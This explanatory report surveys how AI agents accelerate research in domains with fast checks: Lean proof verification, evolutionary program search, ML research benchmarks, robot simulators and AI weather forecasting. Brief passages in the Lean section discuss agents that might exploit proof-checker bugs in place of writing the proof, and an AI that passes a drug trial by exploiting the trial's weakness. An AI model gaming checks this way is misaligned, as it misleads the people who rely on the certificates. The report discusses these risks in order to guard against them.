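The letter P stands for any statement, so the axiom proves everything, including 2 + 2 = 5. Van Doorn used it openly in a project that set out to state theorems without proving them, but it would invalidate a finished proof. Similarly, Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and continues with a warning. The command `#print axioms` reveals both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland's audit of the Riemann proof found only Lean's three standard axioms.

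In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested these defenses on seven tiny files. All seven compiled, though six were flawed. Three of the flawed files had misleading definitions or types and passed every automatic check, including one by a second kernel. The list of axioms exposed two more. The sixth used a setting that skips the kernel, and only a recheck rejected it.

| Flaw | How auditors find it |
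|---|---|
| A definition means something else | A person reads the statement and every definition it uses |
| The library proves a different theorem | Comparison with a separately written statement |
| An added axiom or an unfinished step | The list of axioms |
| The proof never went through the kernel | A recheck of the exported proof |
| The kernel itself has a bug | Several kernels by different programmers |

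The issue in the last row became urgent in 2026, when AI models got good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone had asked it to, but the bugs were real. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, which included four extra kernels that anyone can run with a single command.

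One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so there is some circularity, and con-leche also depends on the software that compiles it. A version in another programming language, con-ron, guards against errors in that software. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have survived only if several independently written programs had all accepted it. A misunderstanding about the statement is now a much more likely source of error than the kernel, though even that is hard to imagine for the Riemann hypothesis, which can be stated in one line.

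### What a certificate is worth without understanding

KIberblick's German report on the certification, *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (November 22, 2026), pointed out that nobody had yet understood the proof. Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston measured success in mathematics by whether it helps people understand the subject and think about it more clearly. He learned this from his own work in the 1970s, when he proved theorem after theorem about foliations, a topic in geometry, and other mathematicians left the field because they expected him to solve what remained. He concluded that they had wanted a way of thinking more than a list of answers.

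In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao posed a thought experiment, which Hullman (2026) discusses in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*. Suppose an AI has produced a cancer treatment that comes with a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. Tao asked whether people would be comfortable taking it. Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer obviously would.

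Hullman thinks defenders of understanding lose this argument as soon as they treat understanding as a state of mind that is just a pleasant addition to the cure. She argues that understanding matters when something goes wrong. The AI might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in the trial itself, and if a paper's claims fail and its authors can't explain it, there is nobody to consult.

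This argument is strong for drugs but weaker for theorems. A formal certificate for a drug can only cover a model of the body, and the model may be wrong. Anyone who doubts a theorem can run the checkers again, so its authors don't have to vouch for it. Hullman notes that mathematics is unusual in separating correctness so clearly from understanding. But a certificate can't help with the next problem. A mathematician who wants to adapt a proof has to know which ideas make it work, and those are hard to find in 17 million lines.

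Correct results also have value before anyone understands them. Gary Miller's 1976 test can quickly determine whether a number is prime, but its guarantee depended on a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's library also proves that form for Dirichlet L-functions, the case the test needs, so the guarantee now holds unconditionally. Many other theorems in number theory make the same assumption, and mathematicians can now drop it without reading the Lean proof.

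Institutions are still working out what to reward. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis under rules that predate AI, and early in December it had not decided who should get the money, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI but requires a video in which one of them explains the work. Its program committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The video is a check on the authors' understanding, which a proof assistant can't test.

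### Choosing the problem and the definitions

A proof assistant works on a statement that someone has already chosen. It doesn't assess whether a theorem is important, and it accepts a clumsy definition as readily as an elegant one if both are consistent. Definitions in a shared library affect everyone who builds on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but oppose calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They warn that doing it badly would waste resources and probably cause lasting damage.

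Faster proving also makes good questions scarcer, because it gives mathematicians a reason to keep their best ones to themselves. Even a rumor that someone is working on a promising problem can now set off a large AI effort to solve it first. Such secrecy would slow the first step of the research loop, proposing an idea, while checking keeps getting faster.

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, published on November 30, 2026, show the limits of certification. Lattice systems protect data with geometric problems that should be hard even for quantum computers to solve. An internal Claude model produced four papers with machine-checked proofs. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quasi-polynomial-time quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, which means its running time grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of the problem's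 size.

The proof certifies that growth rate. A bank choosing an encryption system needs to know other things, such as whether the attack applies to the exact scheme it uses, how many steps it would take to break a key of realistic length, and when anyone could build the quantum computer. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had already discussed the results at a closed meeting at MIT in November. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main US standards. It also expects the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue moving to post-quantum systems.

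## Benchmark scores in program search and machine learning research

Much of the research that agents do in algorithm design and machine learning relies on numerical scores. A score ranks even failed attempts, so an agent can build on the best of them long before it has a solution, whereas a proof assistant only accepts or rejects a finished proof.

### Evolving a program

Evolutionary program search keeps a collection of programs with their scores and repeats five steps:

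1. Pick a parent program from the collection, favoring high scores.
2. Have a language model alter it.
3. Run the new program.
4. Score the result with an evaluation program that a person supplied.
5. Add the new program to the collection, where the best ones become future parents.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch, a DeepMind system, applied this method to the cap set problem. A point is a list of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and a cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line. In eight dimensions (*n* = 8) there are 6,561 points, so nobody can try every collection. FunSearch evolved a short function that gave each point a priority. A fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line, and the score was the number of points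 it added. Using about a million samples from its language model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known in eight dimensions.

FunSearch could evolve only 10 to 20 lines of code, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files and needs thousands of samples instead of millions, so each evaluation can take longer. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes about 100 hours of computing per candidate as feasible. To save time, the system tries each candidate on small cases first and drops it if it does badly.

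AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of its kind, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, takes 49. The reduction compounds for larger matrices because the method also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers. Two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices need five levels of blocks, so the number of multiplications is (48/49)⁵ times the number Strassen's method needs, or about 10 percent lower.

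In later work, AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for an object instead of building one directly. Each search program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on many of its 67 mathematics problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 and improved on it in several. On one of the easier problems, a cheap language model beat the published bound for a few dollars.

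The choice of score made a large difference. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than simply counting the touching pairs, because it improves whenever two cylinders move closer together. Most small movements leave the count unchanged, which gives the search no direction.

People still have to design these scores, which may take months even if the evaluation then runs in seconds. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and hidden constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

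Several open systems now use the same method. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Google has also applied AlphaEvolve to its own infrastructure. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that previously took people months.

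### Scores that are the goal

A larger cap set is itself the result mathematicians wanted, and a computer can confirm its size conclusively. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program can take each of the 130,816 pairs among the 512 points and check that the third point is not in the set. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) addresses a similar problem, finding the largest number of ones that a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing certain patterns.

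Even a tiny gain counts when it can be checked exactly. AlphaEvolve packed circles into a square so that their radii added up to 2.6358, 0.07 percent more than the previous record of 2.6340. Anyone can verify the improvement by checking that no circles overlap. The score doesn't show whether a better packing exists, which would take a proof.

Most scores in machine learning are proxies for something broader. A model's accuracy on 500 mathematics questions is used to estimate its ability to answer other questions, and a gain of 0.07 percent would be far smaller than the error from the choice of questions. An agent that picks the best of many models on the same test can also overfit to it. The time needed to train a small model exactly measures success in a speed competition, but AI developers care about it mainly as a sign of what would speed up the training of a large model.

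### A machine learning idea from proposal to score

Si, Yang and colleagues built a system that turns written ideas into scores (*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, 2026). One of its two tasks was to cut the training time of the 124-million-parameter model in the NanoGPT speedrun.

In each trial, a language model first describes an idea in ordinary words, such as averaging parameters over recent training steps. The system then generates ten versions of the code change in parallel, and the model can make up to two attempts to repair a version that doesn't fit the existing program. The first version that fits goes to a scheduler, which runs it when eight graphics processors are free. Training lasts 25 minutes, and the loss on unseen text determines the score. The team used this score as a proxy for training time so that every trial would last equally long, and timed only the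 best recipe at the end.

Each round of the search tested 80 ideas. After the first round, half the ideas combined earlier ones that had beaten the starting program, and the rest had to be new. The share of new ideas shrank in later rounds. The second task, which used rounds of 50, was to find a better way to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems.

| Task | Starting program | Best after ten rounds | Best human result |
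|---|---|---|---|
| Training time to a fixed loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

The human results took very different amounts of work. The 68.8 percent came from the best student in a Stanford class, while the 2.1 minutes came from a long series of speedrun records. The agent's best mathematics recipe also depended heavily on small adjustments to its settings. The team did not test whether either recipe would help on other data or with larger models.

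Feedback from the scores improved the search. When GPT-5 wrote the ideas, the best result from three rounds of search was better than the best from 240 independent ideas. But results from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only those from Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds.

### Training on the average

Si and colleagues also tried using the scores as rewards to train a smaller model to propose better ideas. On the mathematics task, the average score rose from 25.3 to 34.3 percent over 40 rounds. Both averages are below the starting program's 48.0 percent because ideas that failed to run counted as zero. The best score in each round showed no upward trend.

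The model learned to favor safe, simple ideas. In the speed task, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the first 128 ideas and 119 of 128 by round 68. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, so the model also learned to reason less.

Suppose a safe idea always scores 50, while an ambitious one scores 65 in one attempt out of four and otherwise crashes, scoring 0. The ambitious idea averages about 16, so reinforcement learning makes it rarer. A search that tries it eight times has a 90 percent chance of getting the 65, and can then keep that program. Reinforcement learning works well when every answer matters, as in helping customers, but in research one excellent result can be worth more than a hundred mediocre ones.

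### How reliably agents beat published methods

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared agents with 61 human experts on seven machine learning tasks. When both had two hours in total per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but most of these solutions scored close to zero. Wijk and colleagues point out that the tasks had clearer goals and shorter feedback loops than real research.

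*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested whether agents can improve on recent research. It used five papers that had won distinctions at leading conferences in 2025, removing each paper's new method from its code but keeping the data, the scoring program and the older methods. An agent running on GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 of model use to beat the older methods, and tried each task three times. Higher is better in every row below.

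| Task and measure | Agent's average | Agent's best | Best older method | Removed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes of images, accuracy | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Splitting materials science text into tokens, F1 score | 14.1 | 42.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Matching images to text, recall | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explaining time-series predictions, CPD score | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
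| Learning control tasks, average return | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

Only one of the 15 runs, on the time-series task, beat the best older method. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an improvement of 11.5 percent, the average of two measures. The run was 31 percent better on the measure in the table and 8 percent worse on the other. It also beat the removed method on the first measure, so the agent did find something new, but the result was less clear-cut than it looks from the average.

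The agent completed an average of 26.5 percent of the tasks' 39 smaller parts. To find out whether it lacked good ideas, the team ran it again with a description of the removed method's main idea. It still didn't beat the older methods, which suggests that it had more trouble carrying out the experiments than coming up with ideas. On the control task, for example, it described the method correctly, but its program never produced any of the artificial data the method needs.

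Some agents also failed to recognize that a run had stopped. One running on Claude Opus 4.5 checked a training log at least six times over eight hours and saw the same timestamp each time. It noted this but guessed that the output was delayed, when the training had crashed. The crash could have been detected immediately, but the cycle took most of a working day because the agent misread the log.

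The agents' proposals also lacked variety. In more than 20 runs on the image-learning task, every method they proposed followed the same template, although the names differed.

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 tasks from machine learning papers without any starting code. Each run had 24 hours on one graphics processor, and each agent made at least ten attempts per task. At least one attempt beat the best published result on 4 of the 20 tasks, but only 59.3 percent of attempts produced a valid submission. The agents used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were old when the benchmark appeared.

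Newer agents are much more capable. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents trained a raw language model, which can only continue a text, until it matched the instruction-following version its developer had released. They used public data, some of it generated by stronger models. Across 500 jobs, the agents mostly recombined known methods, settled early on one recipe and rarely checked whether their training data was correct. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents improved three public training recipes without human help, again by combining known techniques.

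### Trials per day

An agent can write a training program in minutes at any scale, but the cost of running it rises steeply with the size of the model. A common approximation puts the number of arithmetic operations in a training run at

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Developers often use about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives *C* ≈ 120*N*². A model ten times as large therefore costs about 100 times as much to train.

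The last column shows how long an agent with 64 graphics processors would take to complete the 126 runs needed to reliably detect an improvement of half a standard deviation when the runs use separate seeds. The calculation is for processors that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a day in total.

| Parameters | Operations per run | Runs per day | Time for 126 runs |
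|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1,840 | 1.6 hours |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 | 6.8 days |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.18 | 1.9 years |

At 10 billion parameters, one run takes 5.4 days, slightly longer than the biologist's five-day assay in the earlier example. Running several at once doesn't help because they share the same 64 processors. The experiment is still executable and largely replayable, but the agent no longer has a speed advantage.

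Agents can save time by abandoning weak trials early. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reports that this made its search up to 2.4 times as efficient. Agents can also screen ideas on small models. In this example, testing 1,000 ideas at 100 million parameters takes about half a day, and retesting the best ten at 1 billion takes another half day. Running the winner once at 10 billion brings the total to six and a half days, whereas testing all 1,000 ideas at that size would take almost 15 years.

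Search results also vary from one run to the next. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary search methods on five problems, with 40 independent searches of 200 steps for each combination of method and problem. On the circle-packing problem, single OpenEvolve searches averaged 2.547, while the best of 40 reached 2.623. The best of 40 EvoX searches reached 2.636, about level with AlphaEvolve's record, although it used a small, cheap language model.

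Published comparisons usually rely on one search per method, sometimes three. Oved and colleagues found that comparisons this small can rank the wrong method first. On a problem about sending data cheaply between cloud data centers, EvoX came last of the three methods with one search and first with 40. The best way to divide a fixed number of steps among searches also depended on the method. On another problem, with 800 steps in total, EvoX did best with 4 long searches and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones.

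### From small models to large ones

Screening ideas on small models works only if the ideas that work best there also work best at full scale. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) tested a mild version of this condition by taking programs that agents had found using ten-minute training runs and running them for an hour. One program reached a given level of error in 30 minutes, while the standard program needed about 45.8 minutes. It was ahead between minutes 15 and 46, so its advantage lasted beyond the original ten minutes but not for the whole hour.

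Gains can also shrink on a larger model. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), an agent used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to search for good selections of training data. When the team tested seven of the selections on a 7-billion-parameter model, the strong ones generally remained competitive. But the top selection's lead over another fell from 5.9 points to 0.14, and the third-best selection dropped to fifth. An agent that had measured only the smaller model would have greatly overestimated the value of the top selection.

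Some effects change direction between setups. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that worked first on an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and then on one with 22 million. Blending pairs of training images reduced accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the smaller model but raised it by 0.77 in the larger one. The number of image categories also grew from 10 to 100, so model size may not be the cause. The agent carried over its old settings without comment and rechecked them only after a person prompted it. The paper recommends labeling every finding with its test conditions and repeating the most important tests when those conditions change.

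### Does computing power set the limit?

*AutoResearch-RL* predicts that once agents do the research, the rate of discovery will depend on "available compute" rather than the number of researchers. Forethought's interviews with AI researchers suggested the same. In experiments by Si and colleagues, ten rounds of search on the speed task took up to 2,700 processor-hours. Reinforcement learning took up to 29,000 processor-hours, used 1,024 processors at a time, and did not improve the best idea.

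More computing often fails to help, and skill limited the agents in the following studies more than hardware did. In ResearchGym, the GPT-5 agent's progress leveled off after about nine hours, and giving its best runs another 12 hours and $10 brought no improvement. The early convergence in Athanor and in two of the three searches by Si and colleagues suggests that agents can also run out of useful ideas.

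This second limit is probably weakening. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Claude Fable 5 closed most of the gap to the human record in almost nine days. An agent that can make good use of nine days of computing is more likely to benefit from ninety, so computing power should limit agents more as they improve.

Agents could also loosen the limit by making training more efficient. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up one routine used in training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. The overall gain was small, as Amdahl's law implies, because the routine accounted for only about a twentieth of the time. The recipe that Si and colleagues found for the speedrun cut the whole run from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, enough for 1.8 times as many trials on the same hardware. Nobody has tested the recipe at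 the scale of a leading company's main models, where a saving that large would matter a great deal.

Much of the disagreement is over how well small experiments predict large ones. If they predict well, an agent can do most of its research in small experiments, running thousands of trials a day, and use the large model only for a final test. Otherwise it has to experiment on the large model itself, where each trial takes days and a reliable comparison can take years.

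## Simulators and recorded data

A simulator is a program that computes what should happen to a system from a given starting state, so it can stand in for a physical trial. An agent can often get an answer in seconds, restore the starting state exactly, and test how a robot falls down the stairs without damaging a real one. But the answer depends on the program's assumptions, such as how slippery the stairs are.

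Many simulated trials can also run at once. *HERO* (2026) describes training a controller for a humanoid robot's hands in 4,096 simulated environments on a single graphics card. Even if the simulations ran no faster than real time, one hour would provide as much practice as 171 days of nonstop trials on one physical robot.

### Equations, records and surrogates

Some simulators solve known equations. A traditional weather model, for example, applies the laws of fluid motion and heat to the current state of the atmosphere. It can simulate conditions nobody has recorded, as long as the equations still hold, but it needs a supercomputer.

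Others rely on patterns in past data. CLIPER5, which Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues describe in *Forecast Verification Report* (2026), predicts a hurricane's path from its current motion and the behavior of past storms. It uses no information about the surrounding atmosphere. It takes little computing power, but past storms provide little basis for a prediction when a new storm behaves differently.

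A learned surrogate is a neural network that imitates a slower simulator, or a large body of measurements, using a fraction of the resources. The European weather centre has run a learned forecasting system alongside its physics-based one since February 2025, and ECMWF (2025) reports that the learned system uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. A surrogate can reproduce errors in its training data and introduce new ones.

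### What a proxy is worth

Suppose an agent can simulate *n* candidate designs but build only one. Let *S* be a candidate's simulated quality and *R* its real quality, each measured in standard deviations from the average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

*R* = ρ*S* + √(1 − ρ²) ε

where ε is an error that averages zero and is independent of *S*. If the agent builds the candidate with the highest simulated score, the error term averages out, which leaves

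expected real quality = ρ × (expected largest of *n* values of *S*)

| Candidates simulated | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 1.46 |

If physical tests are exact, the ρ = 1 column also gives the result of physically testing every candidate. With a correlation of 0.3, simulating a million candidates is therefore slightly worse than physically testing ten. The top simulated score is also so badly inflated that the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates appears to be 3.24 standard deviations above average when it is only 0.97 above.

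A few real trials recover much of the quality lost to a poor simulator. If the agent simulates 1,000 candidates, builds the top ten and keeps the one that does best in reality, the expected quality rises from 0.97 to about 2.3 at ρ = 0.3, and from 2.92 to about 3.2 at ρ = 0.9. The best of ten random candidates would have an expected quality of 1.54, so even a poor simulator is useful for choosing what to build.

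The formula fails when its assumptions are false. Researchers usually measure the correlation on ordinary designs, but a search tends to select extreme ones, where the simulator's equations may no longer hold. An optimizer may even select designs that score well because of the simulator's errors, in which case more searching makes the real result worse. The simulator also makes many of the same errors on a thousand variations of one design, so they count as far fewer than a thousand independent candidates.

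Even when the formula holds, a simulator is less useful for choosing among good candidates than among all candidates. If simulated and real scores have a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates, the correlation is only about 0.65 within the top tenth by simulated score.

### Circuits

Digital circuits are close to the ideal case for simulation. Factories make transistors that behave like the idealized switches in the designer's software, so the software can predict the chip's outputs almost perfectly. Manufacturing the first chips usually takes months, while simulating a small circuit takes seconds.

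Simulating a whole processor can be much slower than running the finished chip. A simulator that covers 1,000 clock cycles a second takes 23 days to reproduce one second of work by a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second.

Designers also can't try every input. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, but a 32-bit version has 2⁶⁴, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. In 1994 Intel discovered that its Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly because entries were missing from an internal table. Intel estimated that the error affected one in 9 billion random divisions, and took a $475 million charge to replace the chips.

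Formal tools can close this gap by proving that two circuits give the same output for every input. AlphaEvolve, the program-search system from the previous section, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, and engineers could confirm that the circuit still worked before manufacturing it. Speed and power use are harder to predict because transistors vary slightly, so designers leave a safety margin.

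### Materials

The usual simulation of a new crystal gives chemists only part of what they need to know. They use quantum mechanics to estimate the crystal's energy per atom and compare it with the energies of other arrangements of the same elements. If another crystal or a mixture has lower energy, the new crystal is unstable.

The energy differences between competing crystals are small compared with the errors in calculating them. Suppose a calculation puts a crystal 0.01 electronvolts per atom below its closest competitor, with a standard error of 0.025, which is realistic for chemically similar compounds. Without other information, the crystal has about a 66 percent chance of being the more stable one. The chance is lower in a large search, because the search tends to pick crystals whose errors make them look more stable than they are. Chemists may also have missed a competitor.

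Calculating how stable the crystal is also doesn't show whether anyone can make it, or how. Diamond is about 0.03 electronvolts per atom less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, yet it exists because its atoms can't easily rearrange. Conversely, a stable compound may never appear in the furnace because another one forms first and uses up the ingredients.

In 2023 DeepMind's GNoME project predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and rated about 380,000 of them as stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736, or about 0.2 percent of the stable structures. Nobody had tried to make most of the rest, so this percentage is not a success rate. Robots have since tried to make some predicted compounds, though Ding and colleagues note that others later questioned how one robotic laboratory had identified its products.

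### Robots

Robot control lies between these two cases. The equations of motion are well known, but friction, contact and camera images are hard to reproduce exactly.

*RESET* (2026) describes an agent that writes control programs for robots and improves them in simulation. The agent needed two to eight rounds for each task and robot, with 100 to 320 simulated attempts. The team then ran the finished programs unchanged on four physical robots.

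| Robot | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| xTrainer | 97% | 91% |
| Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 95% |
| ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 76% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 84% | 33% |

The three robots with fixed bases performed almost as well on real hardware as in simulation, but the humanoid failed most of its 40 real trials. In simulation, it had done slightly better than the ARX.

Average success rates can match even when the simulated and real robots fail in different trials, so the team also recreated the object layout of each real trial in the simulator. Simulation and reality gave the same outcome in 95 percent of xTrainer's trials and 90 percent of the ARX's. The ARX result is more impressive because less agreement would be expected by chance. xTrainer nearly always succeeds, so two unrelated sets of results with its success rates would agree about 89 percent of the time,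 compared with about 66 percent for the ARX.

In *Agentic RSR* (2026), an agent solved 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 solutions also worked on the real robot.

### Measuring a simulator's fidelity

Simulator fidelity is how closely a simulator's output matches what happens in reality. The right measure depends on what the simulator is for. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones, but the simulator still ranked the robot controllers correctly. That is good enough for an agent choosing between two controllers, but not for a factory that needs to know how often its robot will fail.

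Robotics researchers often report the correlation between simulated and real scores, together with a measure of ranking mistakes called the mean maximum rank violation. For each controller, they find the controllers that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them. They then average these differences over all controllers. Suppose three controllers succeed 80, 60 and 50 percent of the time in the real world, and the simulator swaps the last two. The differences are 0, 10 and 10 percentage points, so the mean is 6.7. A ranking mistake therefore raises the mean more when the controllers' real success rates are further apart.

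*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned short videos of real scenes into simulated ones, with less than 20 minutes of human work per scene. Controllers' scores in these simulations correlated with their real scores at 0.9 on average, and at 0.81 in the worst of six scenes. Nearly all of the same controllers scored between 90 and 95 percent on Libero, an older simulated benchmark, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. Jain and colleagues still don't consider their system a full replacement for real trials, partly because soft objects and complex contacts remain hard to simulate.

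A simulator's accuracy can depend on which test conditions are changed. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real trials of five controllers. Their average correlations with the real results were 0.73, 0.40 and 0.79. The simulator that averaged 0.73 had a correlation of 0.99 for reworded instructions but only 0.24 for changes in lighting and image quality.

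These figures are imprecise. With only five controllers, a single measured correlation of 0.79 is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.99. Averaging over several kinds of change helps only partly, because the same five controllers appear in each.

Learned simulators have also become useful for evaluating robot controllers. Jain and colleagues tested a model that generates video of what a robot would see next, but it ranked the controllers badly, and its video often showed made-up events when the robot touched an object. In July 2026, however, *RoboWorld* reported a correlation of 0.989 between eight controllers' results in its learned simulator and their results on a leaderboard of real trials. The evaluation took 100 processor-hours.

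### Repairing a simulator

When developers don't know the exact value of something, such as a mass, the lighting or a camera position, they can train the controller in many simulations with different values. This is called domain randomization. If the range is wide enough, real conditions should fall within it. The humanoid in *HERO* needed random variation in the mass of its hands during training; without it, the hands shook. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera position and table height helped most, and controllers trained without variation did poorly on real robots. Too much variation can make a controller slow and overcautious.

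Developers can also calibrate a simulator on real trials. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes methods in which developers run a controller on the robot a few times, adjust the simulator's settings to match the results, and train the controller again. This adds physical trials to the loop, but far fewer than the simulated ones.

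Sometimes the controller needs adjusting instead. *PolaRiS* briefly trained the controllers further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from scenes outside the test. This accustomed them to simulated images and made their scores more predictive, but training for too long lowered the correlation again.

### Weather, an empirical science with a fast check

Weather forecasting is a hard case for the claim that agents move faster where results can be checked by computation. Learned models have improved forecasts quickly, even though weather is an empirical domain and nobody can rerun last week's atmosphere.

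Recorded data let researchers test a weather model without waiting for new weather. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, most AI weather models learn from reanalysis data, which cover the whole globe over several decades. Researchers can then give a model the conditions at a past moment outside its training data and compare its forecast with what happened next. Because a forecast doesn't change the weather, they can check any forecast against the same record.

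This check is fast. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one processor. Producing a forecast every six hours for a year would take 1,460 runs, or about a day on one processor. With 100 processors, an agent could test a new way of correcting the forecasts against a year of weather in about 15 minutes. Retraining the model would take longer.

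New weather then supplies a test that nobody could have trained on. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with its best reconstruction of each storm's path. The average errors for the Atlantic in 2025, which Cangialosi and colleagues report in nautical miles, come to the following in kilometers:

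| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's model | 49 | 123 | 321 |
| Official forecast | 58 | 151 | 312 |
| GFS, the main US physics-based model | 85 | 238 | 671 |
| CLIPER5 | 164 | 544 | 794 |

The center measures a forecast's skill as the percentage by which its error is smaller than that of CLIPER5, which it treats as having no skill. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model had a skill of 77 percent and the official forecast 72 percent. The five-day difference in the Atlantic means little because it comes from 59 forecasts for a small number of storms, and successive forecasts for the same storm tend to err in the same direction. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model was clearly more accurate at five days, with an average error of 162 kilometers compared with 207 for the official forecast.

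DeepMind's hurricane model kept its lead in 2026. In August, alongside a paper in *Nature*, DeepMind announced that the model's three-day forecasts for storms from 2023 and 2024 were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September 6 the model was beating the official track forecasts by up to 30 percent at five days. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

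The results for storm strength are less impressive. Lowry found DeepMind's model about as accurate as the official forecasts, and less accurate than a system that combines several models and corrects their biases. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested AI models on storms from 2025 and found that they predicted the location of strong winds better than a leading physics-based system but underestimated the peak winds.

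Records of past storms also let developers correct forecasting models quickly. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that corrects the European system's tendency to underestimate the strength of storms. Lowry reports that it cut the error in strength by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. The developers learned this without waiting for another hurricane season, although only a new season can confirm it.

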